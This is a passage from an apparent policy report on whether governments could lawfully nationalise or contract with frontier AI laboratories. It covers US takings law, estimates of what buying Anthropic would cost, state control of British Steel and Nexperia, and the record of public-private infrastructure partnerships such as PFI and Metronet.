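Some gaps in the government's position are unrelated to ownership. The 30-day access framework covers models that a company is about to release, but Anthropic has several that it has not released and may never release. A laboratory could use such a model for its own research for months without showing it to the government. Congress could close that gap with a permanent reporting law, which would be far cheaper than a takeover and would not depend on the next renewal of the DPA.

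Staff are harder to secure. Title I's priority power expressly excludes employment contracts, so a president can use it to make a laboratory put government work first but not to make a researcher stay and do that work, a problem nationalisation would not solve either. Baker points to another section that lets experienced people serve the government without pay, but this is unlikely to attract many leading AI researchers.

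No US tool gives the government a reliable right to decide what an unwilling laboratory tries to build next. The government can delay a model, get priority access to it, buy a passive stake in its developer, stop the developer from moving abroad or pay for research that the firm is willing to do. Forced retraining comes closest to setting a firm's research programme, but it has the weakest legal support. To gain the right to set that programme, the government would need the company's agreement, a new law or ownership of the laboratory. China can give such instructions more easily, but it cannot be sure that researchers will carry them out well.

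## What the law allows and what a takeover would cost

A government that decided it needed to own a frontier laboratory would still have to acquire one lawfully and pay for it. Belfield considers this very unlikely in the United States, partly because buying the firms would cost trillions of dollars. Supporters of a takeover can reply that Congress has provided money and legal powers in past emergencies. Court decisions settle much of the legal question, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 provides a basis for estimating the price.

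### The president needs Congress

On 8 April 1952, hours before a strike was due to stop US steel production, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that American troops fighting in Korea could not do without steel. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government while the companies sued.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that a president can seize property only with authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Truman's command of the armed forces did not extend to factories at home, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures in labour disputes. Two laws did let the government requisition property, but Truman had not followed their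 procedures. His lawyers considered the procedures in one of them, the Defense Production Act (DPA), too slow for the crisis.

Courts now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has taken no position, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A president who seized an AI laboratory today would probably be in a weak position, because the DPA's requisition power has lapsed.

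However, winning in court might not help a laboratory much. Truman's government held the steel mills for 55 days before returning them. In that time, officials could copy a laboratory's models and code, and they would keep what they had learned even if a judge ordered them to delete the files.

Even a friendly purchase would require an act of Congress. Harrell notes that the government can buy shares only with money that Congress has appropriated. He also notes that, under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a statute specifically authorises it. The government can argue that a minority stake falls outside that law, but this would be much harder to argue about a laboratory that it owned outright and ran for its own purposes. Congress has passed such laws before, including those that created the passenger railway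 Amtrak in 1970 and funded the bank and carmaker rescues of 2008.

### What counts as just compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts interpret public use broadly, and national security would almost certainly qualify. Compensation is normally fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, with nothing extra for owners who don't want to sell.

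If Congress has authorised a taking, the owners generally cannot stop it and can only sue for compensation. That compensation can cover lost business as well as buildings and machines. During the Second World War, the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could also claim for its customer routes, because it had no other plant from which to serve them. By the same reasoning, a government that took over a laboratory for two years of secret work might have to pay for the business the laboratory lost in the meantime.

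A failing company is much cheaper to take over. In 2008, the US government took almost 80 per cent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. Starr International, formerly AIG's largest shareholder, sued. In 2015, a judge found that the government had exceeded its powers but awarded no damages, because AIG's shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later ruled that Starr had no right to bring the claim. The case supports Schneier and Sanders's proposal to wait until investors give up on the AI companies.

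### Trade secrets, model weights and people

Much of a laboratory's value lies in things a government could copy without removing them. The main case on this is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research on pesticides before it could sell them. The agency could use that research to assess competitors' products and publish some of it.

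The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. A secret's value lies in the right to keep others out, so disclosure can destroy the property even if the owner still has every file. But Monsanto's right to compensation depended on the law in force when the company submitted each piece of research. The law guaranteed confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so using or publishing research submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, a new law set out in advance how the agency would use companies' data, and companies that submitted research accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell.

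Congress could try the same approach with AI by requiring companies to deposit a copy of a powerful model's weights with the government before releasing it. A later case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), makes it less certain that courts would allow this. The Supreme Court struck down a scheme that made raisin growers give part of their crop to the government. It refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A judge would therefore have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a dangerous pesticide or an ordinary product such as raisins. Companies' public descriptions of their models as dangerous would help the government's case.

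Code is the simplest part of a laboratory to take over. Copyright protects it, and a federal law already lets the government use copyrighted or patented work without permission if it pays reasonable compensation afterwards.

Model weights are harder to classify. A training process, not a human author, produces them, so copyright may not cover them, and companies rely mainly on secrecy to protect them. If the government copied a set of weights and kept its copy secure, the company could go on selling the model and might have lost little more than a licence fee. If the copy leaked, the company could lose most of what the model was worth.

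Taking over a laboratory's property would not give the government a right to its employees' work. The Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude, and American courts do not force people to carry out employment contracts. The government could forbid researchers to reveal what they know, but it could not make them have new ideas. Staff could resign right after the takeover. Compensation to shareholders would still, in effect, include payment for them, because a laboratory's market price reflects an expectation that most of them will stay.

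### Britain can nationalise by statute

The British Parliament can nationalise a company by passing an ordinary law, and no court can strike that law down. The main outside limit is the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), shipbuilding and aircraft companies that Britain had nationalised in 1977 complained that their compensation was far too low. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them, holding that compensation must be reasonably related to the property's value but may fall short of the full market price when a state is pursuing economic reform.

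Britain has also shown how quickly a parliament can give ministers control of a company without taking ownership of it. In spring 2025, British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which it said were losing about £700,000 a day, and had stopped ordering enough raw materials to keep them running. Ministers had little time, because a blast furnace may never work again if its cooling isn't controlled. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day.

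The act lets ministers direct how a steel company uses its assets, and take over the site if the company does not obey. It did not transfer any shares. Officials moved in, bought coal and iron ore, and kept the furnaces running, which had cost more than £200 million by the end of 2025. Jingye still owned the company then and was negotiating with the government about its future. The business secretary had told Parliament in April that public ownership was the likely option.

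This was an unusually pure case of soft nationalisation, in which the state made the decisions and paid the bills while a foreign company remained the legal owner. It suited a steelworks because the government mainly wanted to keep the furnaces running. Ministers could issue similar orders to Google DeepMind's British company if Parliament passed a law allowing it, but Alphabet could continue the research in California.

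### Nexperia and control without purchase

The Dutch government tried something similar with a company that had important operations abroad. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers, and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025, the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. His order barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets, technology or staff without his permission. He said he feared that the company's European production and know-how would leave the country.

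The Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam, went further at the request of Nexperia's European managers. It suspended the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. Wingtech still owned the company but had lost control of it, and the Dutch state had paid nothing.

China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged about 70 per cent of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. On 19 November, after talks with Beijing, Karremans suspended his order. The court's measures remained in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company. By then the Dutch headquarters and the Chinese factories were operating as rivals, and the headquarters had stopped supplying the factories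 with silicon wafers.

Taking control of Nexperia without buying it therefore cost the Dutch treasury little but cost the company's customers a lot, because the order applied only to what was in the Netherlands and the last stage of production was in China. An AI laboratory would be exposed in the same way if it depended on data centres in a country that objected to the takeover.

### Foreign shareholders

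Foreign owners have further protection under investment treaties, most of which require "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation for expropriation. The US secretary of state Cordell Hull made the phrase famous in a 1938 dispute over American-owned land in Mexico. In practice it means fair market value, paid without delay and in money the investor can take out of the country. Where no treaty applies, the standard is less settled. A 1962 resolution of the UN General Assembly calls only for "appropriate" compensation, which many newly independent states understood to mean less.

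An investment treaty protects only investors from the other country that signed it. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, has invested in Anthropic, and the US-Singapore trade agreement lets investors take expropriation claims to arbitration. An American pension fund with the same shares would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment. Both should receive about the same compensation, so in a US takeover the treaties would mainly add a second set of legal claims. Wingtech has more to gain from a treaty, because it could argue that the Dutch measures were an indirect expropriation even though it kept its shares.

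### The price of one laboratory

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when it went public (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed their first day at $97 (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). On 3 December they reached $118.855, which valued the company at $1.57 trillion, about four times its value in February (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*).

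Some outlets give much higher valuations, apparently because they count more shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) values the company at about $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price, which implies 18 billion shares. The valuation used here, $1.57 trillion at $118.855 a share, implies only 13 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and others are entitled to receive later. A government buying the whole company would have to pay for those too, raising the price to about $2.1 trillion, so the calculation here may understate the cost of a takeover.

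Bidders for listed companies often pay 20 to 40 per cent above the market price, so a premium of 30 per cent is a reasonable assumption for an agreed purchase. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives a cost of $107,000 per worker per month, which implies about 5,300 staff at that quarterly total. Doubling their pay for two years to retain them would cost an extra $13.6 billion.

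The company has also promised to buy or lease a great deal of computing capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about half of the total falls before the end of 2030.

| Item | Basis | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Market value on 3 December 2026 | 1,570 |
| Premium | 30 per cent | 471 |
| Retention pay | Double pay for two years | 14 |
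| Cost of the purchase | | 2,055 |
| Computing obligations | Purchases and leases to 2045 | 901 |
| Purchase and obligations together | | 2,956 |

The US government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research and development of all kinds. Buying Anthropic would cost about as much as ten years of that spending, or nearly 15 years including the company's computing obligations. The government would get some of its money back at once, because the company had $131 billion on hand even before the listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

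The computing obligations should not simply be added to the price, because investors have already allowed for them and customers' payments are supposed to cover them. They matter if customers leave, because the company owes much of the money however little capacity it uses, while many customers can cancel at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Revenue was just under $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year at that rate (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Obligations of $70.7 billion fall due in the year from 30 September 2026. If half the revenue disappeared after a takeover, about $34 billion would remain, and taxpayers would have to find another $37 billion or so for computing in the first year, before paying any staff.

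Retention pay is less than 1 per cent of the total, although staff would be the hardest asset for a government to replace. The pay may also fail to keep them, because many employees own shares, and a purchase at a 30 per cent premium would make them richer and give them less reason to keep working.

If the government borrowed $2.05 trillion at 4.5 per cent to buy the laboratory, it would pay about $92 billion a year in interest, but it would own a company that it could later sell. The real cost would be the difference between the price it paid and what the laboratory was worth afterwards. If the takeover halved the company's value from $1.57 trillion, that cost would be nearly $1.3 trillion. The cost therefore depends partly on whether the laboratory would keep its lead under state ownership.

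The government could not gain control of Anthropic just by buying shares on the stock market. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single founders' share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds another class of share that elects most of the board. The government would need the agreement of both holders, or a law that took every class of share. A court would have difficulty valuing the founders' share and the trust's shares, because they carry no right to profits but a buyer who wanted control might pay a great deal for them.

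### If the threat has already lowered the price

A government might hope to lower the price by frightening investors with talk of a takeover. If such talk cut Anthropic's value by 40 per cent, to $942 billion, an agreed purchase at the same premium would cost about $1.22 trillion instead of $2.04 trillion, a saving of more than $800 billion.

In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), a case about land for a reservoir, the US Supreme Court held that compensation must not be reduced for any loss of value caused by the prospect of the taking. Otherwise a government could lower the price of a property by announcing that it would take it. Many investment treaties contain a similar rule. When Britain nationalised its shipbuilders in 1977, it based compensation on the companies' value in the six months up to the end of February 1974, before the government that nationalised them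 came to power. The companies still objected, because high inflation had made those values out of date.

The rule applies only to the part of the fall that the threat caused. If other AI companies had lost 15 per cent over the same period, a court might conclude that Anthropic would have fallen as much anyway, and set compensation at about $1.33 trillion. Measures such as an export ban or a supply-chain designation would be more disputed, because they also lower a company's value but the government would say it had imposed them for security reasons. The shareholders would have to show that the measures were part of a plan to take the company.

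The same principle can reduce what owners are paid. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay the part of a tugboat's price that came from the government's own urgent wartime demand for tugs. If investors bid up a laboratory's price because they expected the armed forces to become dependent on it, the government could ask a court to exclude that increase from the compensation.

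None of these rules protects shareholders who agree to sell. In jhallard's scenario, official pressure weakens a laboratory until it accepts a rescue. A company that has signed a rescue agreement has few grounds for asking a judge to recalculate the price. A government that wanted to pay less would therefore do better to wait until the company needed to sell than to seize it.

### Would a takeover really cost trillions?

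In September 2024, Belfield claimed that a takeover would cost trillions of dollars. That figure was too high for the independent laboratories alone. A month later, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and Anthropic's last valuation was below $20 billion. The government could have bought both at a 30 per cent premium for about $230 billion. The price would have reached trillions only if the government had also bought Google, Microsoft or another of the giant companies in his proposed partnership.

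The claim is now correct even for a single laboratory. Anthropic alone would cost about $2 trillion in an agreed purchase, and at least $1.57 trillion in a compulsory one at today's price. Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $3.7 trillion with the premium, based on the OpenAI valuation reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). This total excludes Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet.

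These prices could fall as quickly as they rose. A crash would make a takeover affordable, but the laboratories would also seem least worth having then. At present, a government that mainly wants a particular model could take a copy of its weights under a new law and compensate the company for the copy, which would cost far less than a takeover. The copy would soon be out of date, but the government could take the next model's weights on the same terms.

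## Forms of partnership in infrastructure and how they have performed

A government that contracts with an AI laboratory avoids the $2 trillion cost of buying one, but the contract is good value only if the firm delivers what the government wanted. Frontier AI partnerships are too new to show whether firms would. Governments have contracted with firms for roads, hospitals, water and railways for much longer, and auditors and economists have studied some of the results.

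### Six contracts and who pays under them

Infrastructure contracts differ in how much of the work and risk the firm takes on. The table lists them roughly from the least private responsibility to the most.

| Contract | What the firm does | Who pays the firm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management contract | Runs a public facility for a few years | The government, through a fee | Water supply in Amman, Jordan, 1999–2006 |
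| Lease | Runs a public facility at its own commercial risk | Users; the firm keeps part of each bill and passes the rest to the state owner | Urban water in Senegal, run by Sénégalaise des Eaux from 1996 |
| Design-build-finance-operate | Designs, finances, builds and maintains an asset | The government, through a yearly charge once the asset opens | Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital, England, opened in 2001 |
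| Build-operate-transfer | Builds and runs a facility, then hands it over | Often a single state buyer, under a long purchase contract | Phu My 2.2, a gas power station in Vietnam, handed over in 2025 after 20 years |
| Concession | Builds or runs an asset and bears the risk of low demand | Users | The Millau Viaduct in France, where the builder Eiffage collects tolls until 2079 |
| Joint venture | Owns part of the company that provides the service | Users or the government pay the company, and the partners share its profits | Aguas de Cartagena, a water company owned mainly by a Colombian city and a Spanish firm since 1995 |

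The main financial difference is who loses money if too few people use the asset. Eiffage spent about €400 million on the viaduct and loses money if drivers take another road. The Norwich hospital's owners receive their yearly charge however many patients come, as long as the building is available and in good order. Joint ventures are the hardest to place on the scale, because the private share can be large or small. The government is also both part-owner of the company and its customer or regulator.

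### Why the same firm might build and operate

The main economic argument for public-private partnerships (PPPs) is that a firm that must run what it builds has a reason to build it well, though this incentive can also do harm.

Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, sets out both effects in a simple model of a prison. The builder can make two kinds of change that the contract does not rule out. One, at a cost of *i*, makes the building both better and cheaper to run, such as a sturdier or airier design. The other, at a cost of *e*, makes it cheaper to run but worse. Hart's example is an electric fence that lets a prison employ fewer guards, which may not be what the government had in mind. The benefit to society, B, and the running cost, C, are then:

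B = B₀ + β(i) − b(e)

C = C₀ − γ(i) − c(e)

If building and running the prison are contracted separately, the builder gains nothing from either change, so it makes neither. Under a joint contract it makes both, because both lower the running cost C. But it spends too little on the good change because it ignores the benefit β(i) to everyone else, and too much on the bad one because it ignores the harm b(e).

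Hart concludes that a joint contract is better when the government can specify the service well but not the building, and that separate contracts are better in the opposite case. He tentatively suggests that joint contracts suit hospitals, where measuring how patients are treated may be easier than specifying such a complex building, but not prisons or schools. Britain has nevertheless built many schools through partnerships. Hart's worry applies less to these schools because the firm maintains the building while the state still employs the teachers.

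He also rejects the common argument that private firms provide cheaper finance or insurance. It is hard to imagine anyone better able to borrow or bear risk than a government that can tax.

### When ownership beats a contract

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) compare a government hiring a firm to provide a service with a government employing its own manager. They assume that a contract can describe the basic service but not every later improvement, so whoever has residual control decides which changes go ahead.

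In their model, the manager can work on cutting costs or on raising quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), while work on quality brings a net benefit of β(i). A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving. To be paid for better quality, it must bargain with the government, and it gets half the benefit. A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the employee and still use part of the idea. The symbol λ stands for the share of an idea's value that would be lost without the person who had it. Each manager keeps working until another pound of effort brings back only a pound:

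| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2) × [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2) × β′(i) = 1 |

The contractor cuts costs too far because it ignores the damage to quality, b′(e), while the employee takes that damage into account but has little reason to try anything new.

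A hypothetical prison shows that either public or private management can be better, depending on how much harm a cost-saving measure causes. A new staffing plan would save £2 million, but devising it would take effort the manager values at £1 million. A training programme for prisoners would bring a net benefit of £1 million and take £0.4 million of effort. With λ set at one half, a public employee gets a quarter of the value of any idea. The staffing plan also leads to violence that the contract does not measure, and the resulting harm is £1.9 million in the first case and £0.2 million in the second.

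| £ million | Harm of 1.9 | Harm of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's profit from the staffing plan | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Society's gain from the staffing plan | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| Society's gain from the training programme | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total with a contractor, who does both | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Total with a public employee, who does neither | 0 | 0 |

Public ownership comes out ahead in the first case only because the manager changes nothing. An irreplaceable manager (λ = 1) would get half the value of the training programme, enough to make it worth the effort, and public ownership would then produce a gain of £0.6 million in both cases. Its lead in the first case would widen, but it would still be behind in the second.

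Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, which by this reasoning strengthens the case for public ownership. But the model also assumes that the manager and the government are partly locked into working together, whereas AI researchers can leave.

Competition favours private supply. If users pay for a service themselves, can judge its quality and have many suppliers to choose from, a firm that reduces quality has to accept a lower price. Hart and colleagues find that in that case private firms have exactly the right incentives. Ordinary computing time comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because a customer can measure how fast a program runs and move to another provider, but secret work on a guarded site does not.

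The model initially assumes an honest government that wants the best for society. Without this assumption, corruption leads to too much contracting out, because a politician can extract a larger bribe for a whole prison than for a warden's job. Patronage has the opposite effect, because politicians can use public jobs to buy votes.

### Is private finance worth its extra cost?

Hart's model leaves out the cost of borrowing. Governments borrow more cheaply than firms, so a firm that finances a project must save the government enough in other ways to make up the difference. Officials test this against an estimate of what the project would cost with public money, called the public sector comparator.

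Suppose a hospital costs £100 million to build. The government can borrow at 3 per cent and a firm at 5 per cent, and either would repay the money in equal instalments over 30 years.

| £ million | Public borrowing | Private finance |
|---|---|---|
| Payment each year | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Total paid over 30 years | 153 | 195 |
| Value today, discounted at 3 per cent | 100 | 127.5 |

Private finance therefore costs £27.5 million more in today's money. In return, the firm promises to bear any overrun. If comparable public projects overrun by 40 per cent on average, that promise is worth £40 million and the partnership saves £12.5 million. If they overrun by 15 per cent, the partnership makes a net loss of £12.5 million compared with public finance. Any savings on maintenance would also count in the partnership's favour.

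The government can also buy protection against overruns separately. If a builder would accept a fixed price for an extra £10 million, the publicly financed hospital would cost £110 million, still well below the cost of the partnership. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, notes in its briefing *PFI and PF2* (2018) that fixed-price contracts can limit overruns on publicly financed projects. Private finance for the construction period alone could do the same, but no British PFI contract had used it.

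The comparison also depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which officials reduce the value of future payments. The British test used 6.09 per cent including inflation, well above what the government paid to borrow. At that rate, the private payments in the example are worth about £89 million today. If the comparator assumes that the government pays the full £100 million for the public hospital at once, the partnership looks £11 million cheaper before any benefits are counted. When the National Audit Office reworked past assessments to let the government spread its payments too, most of them favoured public finance. The Treasury disputes this criticism and considers the cost of government borrowing irrelevant to the choice.

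The Treasury's position has a reasonable argument behind it. Lenders charge the government little because taxpayers stand behind the debt, and taxpayers also bear the overruns on public projects without being paid for it. Part of the firm's higher interest rate is a visible price for that risk. This justifies counting the risk carefully in the comparator, but not using a discount rate that makes any payment look small if it is far enough away.

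### What the Private Finance Initiative delivered

Britain has used this kind of contract on a large scale. Under the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), which began in 1992, and its very similar successor, PF2, a specially created company borrowed the money to build a school, hospital or road. The public body then paid a yearly charge, usually for 25 to 30 years. By 2018, more than 700 deals were operating, with a capital value of about £60 billion. The charges came to £10.3 billion in 2016–17, with another £199 billion due by the 2040s. They cover maintenance, and often services such as cleaning, as well as construction.

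The record on construction is fairly good. Five of the eight government departments that answered the watchdog's question said PFI made building costs more certain. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025), which draws on more than 140 of its earlier publications, reports OECD research that found partnerships were usually on time and on budget, but found no evidence that they produced better infrastructure in rich countries. Greater certainty did not necessarily make building cheaper. The education department found that the method of finance made little or no difference to what its new schools cost to build, and some PFI contractors charged more to cover unforeseen costs.

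PFI hospitals were also better maintained. Their contracts required them to keep their buildings to a set standard, so they spent more on upkeep. Elsewhere in the health service, managers could postpone repairs, and the backlog of critical repairs grew by more than half in one year, to £2.3 billion in 2015–16. Public bodies could have protected their maintenance budgets without private finance, but few did.

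Running costs under PFI were disappointing. The watchdog found that hospital services cost about the same with or without PFI, and later figures from London showed that cleaning and similar services cost more under PFI, although the standards may have differed. Hart and colleagues' model predicts lower costs under private control. The results probably differed partly because PFI contracts set standards for maintenance and many services, which left firms less room to cut. Firms also charged for risks that might never arise. In 2012, the health department found that bidders were pricing insurance 20 per cent above the market rate in case it became more expensive.

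Finance was the clearest extra cost. Investors in deals signed from 2013 generally expected to earn 2 to 4 percentage points more than the government paid to borrow. For one group of schools, total payments were about 40 per cent higher than with government borrowing, and a parliamentary committee put the difference for a hospital at 70 per cent. The school and hospital figures overstate the difference because they add up payments made decades apart without discounting them, but private finance also cost more in the worked example.

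The contracts were also hard to change. Liverpool City Council was paying about £4 million a year for Parklands High School, which stood empty. The council expected to pay £47 million for the school between 2017–18 and 2027–28, although it had cost about £24 million to build. At another school, fees raised the bill for £60,000 of building work to more than £100,000.

Investors could also profit from changes that the government had not foreseen. Once the Norwich hospital was finished and the riskiest stage was over, its owners borrowed more against it on better terms. Their expected return rose to about 60 per cent a year, and the hospital trust received less than a third of the gain. Later contracts require investors to share such profits. At the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, the company keeps 70 per cent of any gain above a return of 11.4 per cent, and 40 per cent of any gain above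 13.5 per cent.

It is still unclear whether PFI was worth the money overall, because the Treasury never collected the data needed to measure its benefits. Public bodies had a strong reason to use it anyway. Most PFI debt did not count towards the main measure of government debt, and five of the six departments able to answer said they could not have afforded the investment from their capital budgets. In the health service, PFI paid for about £0.9 billion of extra investment a year in its first 12 years. By 2018, the contracts were costing the service more than £2 billion a year.

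### Britain tries again

The British government stopped signing PFI deals in 2018, but it is now planning a new kind of partnership. In its infrastructure strategy of June 2025, it promised to consider partnerships for taxpayer-funded projects, but only "in very limited circumstances", as The Construction Index reported. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a promise to "move on from the failures of PFI and PF2".

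The first large use will be neighbourhood health centres, which put family doctors, diagnostic tests and other services in one building. The government plans 250 centres by 2035, according to Burges Salmon's *A first look at the new neighbourhood health framework*, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *10 Year Capital Plan to rebuild NHS and bring care closer* (2026) confirmed that total in July. Of the 120 centres due by 2030, 50 will be refurbished buildings and 70 will be new. Private finance will pay for 56 of the new ones and public money for the other 14, according to Tanner's *Four in five new neighbourhood health centres* (2026).

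In March 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the new model would differ from PFI, and the health minister replied that officials were still developing it with the market, according to Parallel Parliament's *Neighbourhood Health Centres* (2026). The government had therefore decided how many centres to finance privately before it had a contract to assess. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also finds, in *Government's use of private finance for infrastructure*, that the Treasury has not identified which ways of financing give value for money for which kinds of asset.

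The programme could provide the evidence that PFI never did by comparing 14 publicly financed and 56 privately financed health centres, built in the same years for the same purpose. The comparison would be unusually fair if officials recorded each centre's costs and condition, starting before the first ones open, and allowed for any differences in the sites chosen for private finance. Public funding has its own difficulties. In November 2026, the Health and Social Care Committee's *Plan needed to cut red tape and deliver GP practices* (2026) criticised the government for lacking a detailed plan to remove the paperwork and funding problems that stop doctors upgrading their premises. Many of the centres are supposed to go in these premises.

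### Metronet and the London Underground

Metronet was one of the most expensive failures of a British public-private partnership. In 2003, London Underground signed 30-year contracts for private companies to maintain and renew its tracks, trains and stations, while public employees kept running the trains. Metronet won the contracts for nine lines. The contracts specified results, such as reliability and journey times, and let the company choose its methods.

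This kind of joint contract should encourage durable work, but Metronet's five shareholders were also its main suppliers, including the train maker Bombardier and the engineering firm Balfour Beatty. A shareholder could lose its investment if Metronet failed, but until then it earned money from the work Metronet ordered. Together the five had invested about £350 million, which was small compared with the value of the contracts, and Metronet's managers had little power to make them hold down costs.

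Metronet's lenders had little reason to intervene, because London Underground had guaranteed 95 per cent of the company's debt. When costs rose, Metronet asked the contract's independent arbiter to make London Underground pay much more. He allowed only a fraction of what it wanted, and the company went into administration in July 2007. The government provided about £1.7 billion to help repay the guaranteed debt. Much of that money had paid for real improvements, so Parliament's auditors put the direct loss to taxpayers at between £170 million and £410 million.

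Public ownership of the railway helped when the contractor failed. London's transport authority took over the work in 2008 and the trains kept running. The third contract, with Tube Lines, went better, but even this well-run company could not settle in advance what such a long programme would cost. The authority bought it in 2010 after a dispute over the price of the next seven and a half years.

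The state had tried to pass on the risk of running a service that it could not allow to stop. A government would be in the same position if its armed forces depended on a frontier laboratory. A contract could make shareholders pay for a failed training run, but the government would probably rescue the laboratory if the loss threatened to close it.

### Why firms and governments renegotiate

Long contracts often change soon after both sides sign them. J. Luis Guasch, an economist at the World Bank, studied more than 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean from the mid-1980s to 2000. The parties renegotiated about 30 per cent of them overall, with rates of 55 per cent in transport and 74 per cent in water. On average, renegotiation came about two years after the award.

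Some contract changes are sensible responses to events. In *Soft Budgets and Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships* (2009), the economists Eduardo Engel, Ronald Fischer and Alexander Galetovic offer a less flattering explanation. Firms bid too low in order to win the contract, expecting to recover the money later, when they no longer face competitors. The government can add a bridge or an extra lane without asking for money in this year's budget, because later governments or future users will pay.

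Their evidence comes from 50 concessions in Chile. Renegotiation added about $2.7 billion, so roughly a quarter of the final $11.3 billion investment was not in the contracts originally put out to competitive bidding. Much of the increase came during construction, before users' needs could have changed, and later administrations would pay for most of it. This fits the economists' explanation well, although it does not prove that every low bid was deliberate.

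One proposal is to count partnership investment as government spending when it happens, which would remove the budgetary reason to renegotiate. In 2010, Chile instead set up an independent technical panel and required competitive tenders for large additional works, and renegotiations fell sharply.

Engel, Fischer and Galetovic also favour concessions without a fixed end date. Each bidder names the total revenue it needs, in today's money, and the lowest bid wins. The concession ends when the firm has collected that sum, so it lasts longer if traffic is light. This removes much of the firm's risk from low demand, which is a common reason for firms to ask for new terms.

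### Publicly backed computing for AI

Governments are now using several of these arrangements to build computing capacity for AI. They differ most in who buys the chips.

| Programme | What the public side provides | What firms provide | Status at the date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to 17 per cent of capital costs from the EU, with at least as much from host countries | Most of the money, and operation | Legal basis approved in January 2026 |
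| US Energy Department sites | Land with access to power | The data centres and their full cost | Four sites chosen in July 2025 |
| US supercomputers with chip firms | Laboratory sites, scientists and part of the money | Machines and investment, in return for a share of their use | Projects at Argonne and Oak Ridge announced in October 2025 |
| Genesis Mission | National laboratories, scientific data and computers | Models, chips and expertise | Agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025 |
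| IndiaAI | A subsidy of up to 40 per cent on users' computing bills | Processors, which the firms own | About 38,000 processors by the end of 2025 |

The European plan is the closest to a conventional PPP. The European Commission wants up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and its first call for interest in 2025 drew 76 responses. If one cost €4 billion, the EU and the host countries would each pay 17 per cent, or about €1.4 billion together, and investors would provide the other €2.6 billion. In return for the public money, public users would get a share of the computing time. The investors would have to sell the rest, so they would face the same competition from American providers as the multinational projects described earlier.

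The Energy Department's data-centre plan is closer to a property lease. The department chose land in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where developers are to build the data centres at their own expense. The government risks little money and can expect rent, but it gets no computing time and no say over what runs there unless a lease provides for them.

The supercomputers involve more sharing. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, Nvidia and Oracle are to provide Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the chipmaker AMD and its partners are to supply two machines, Lux and Discovery, in a venture worth about $1 billion. The companies would also provide capital, the department would host the Oak Ridge machines, and both sides would use them. The most important term in such a contract is which side has priority when both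 want the whole machine. A government entitled only to half the hours each year could get them at the wrong time.

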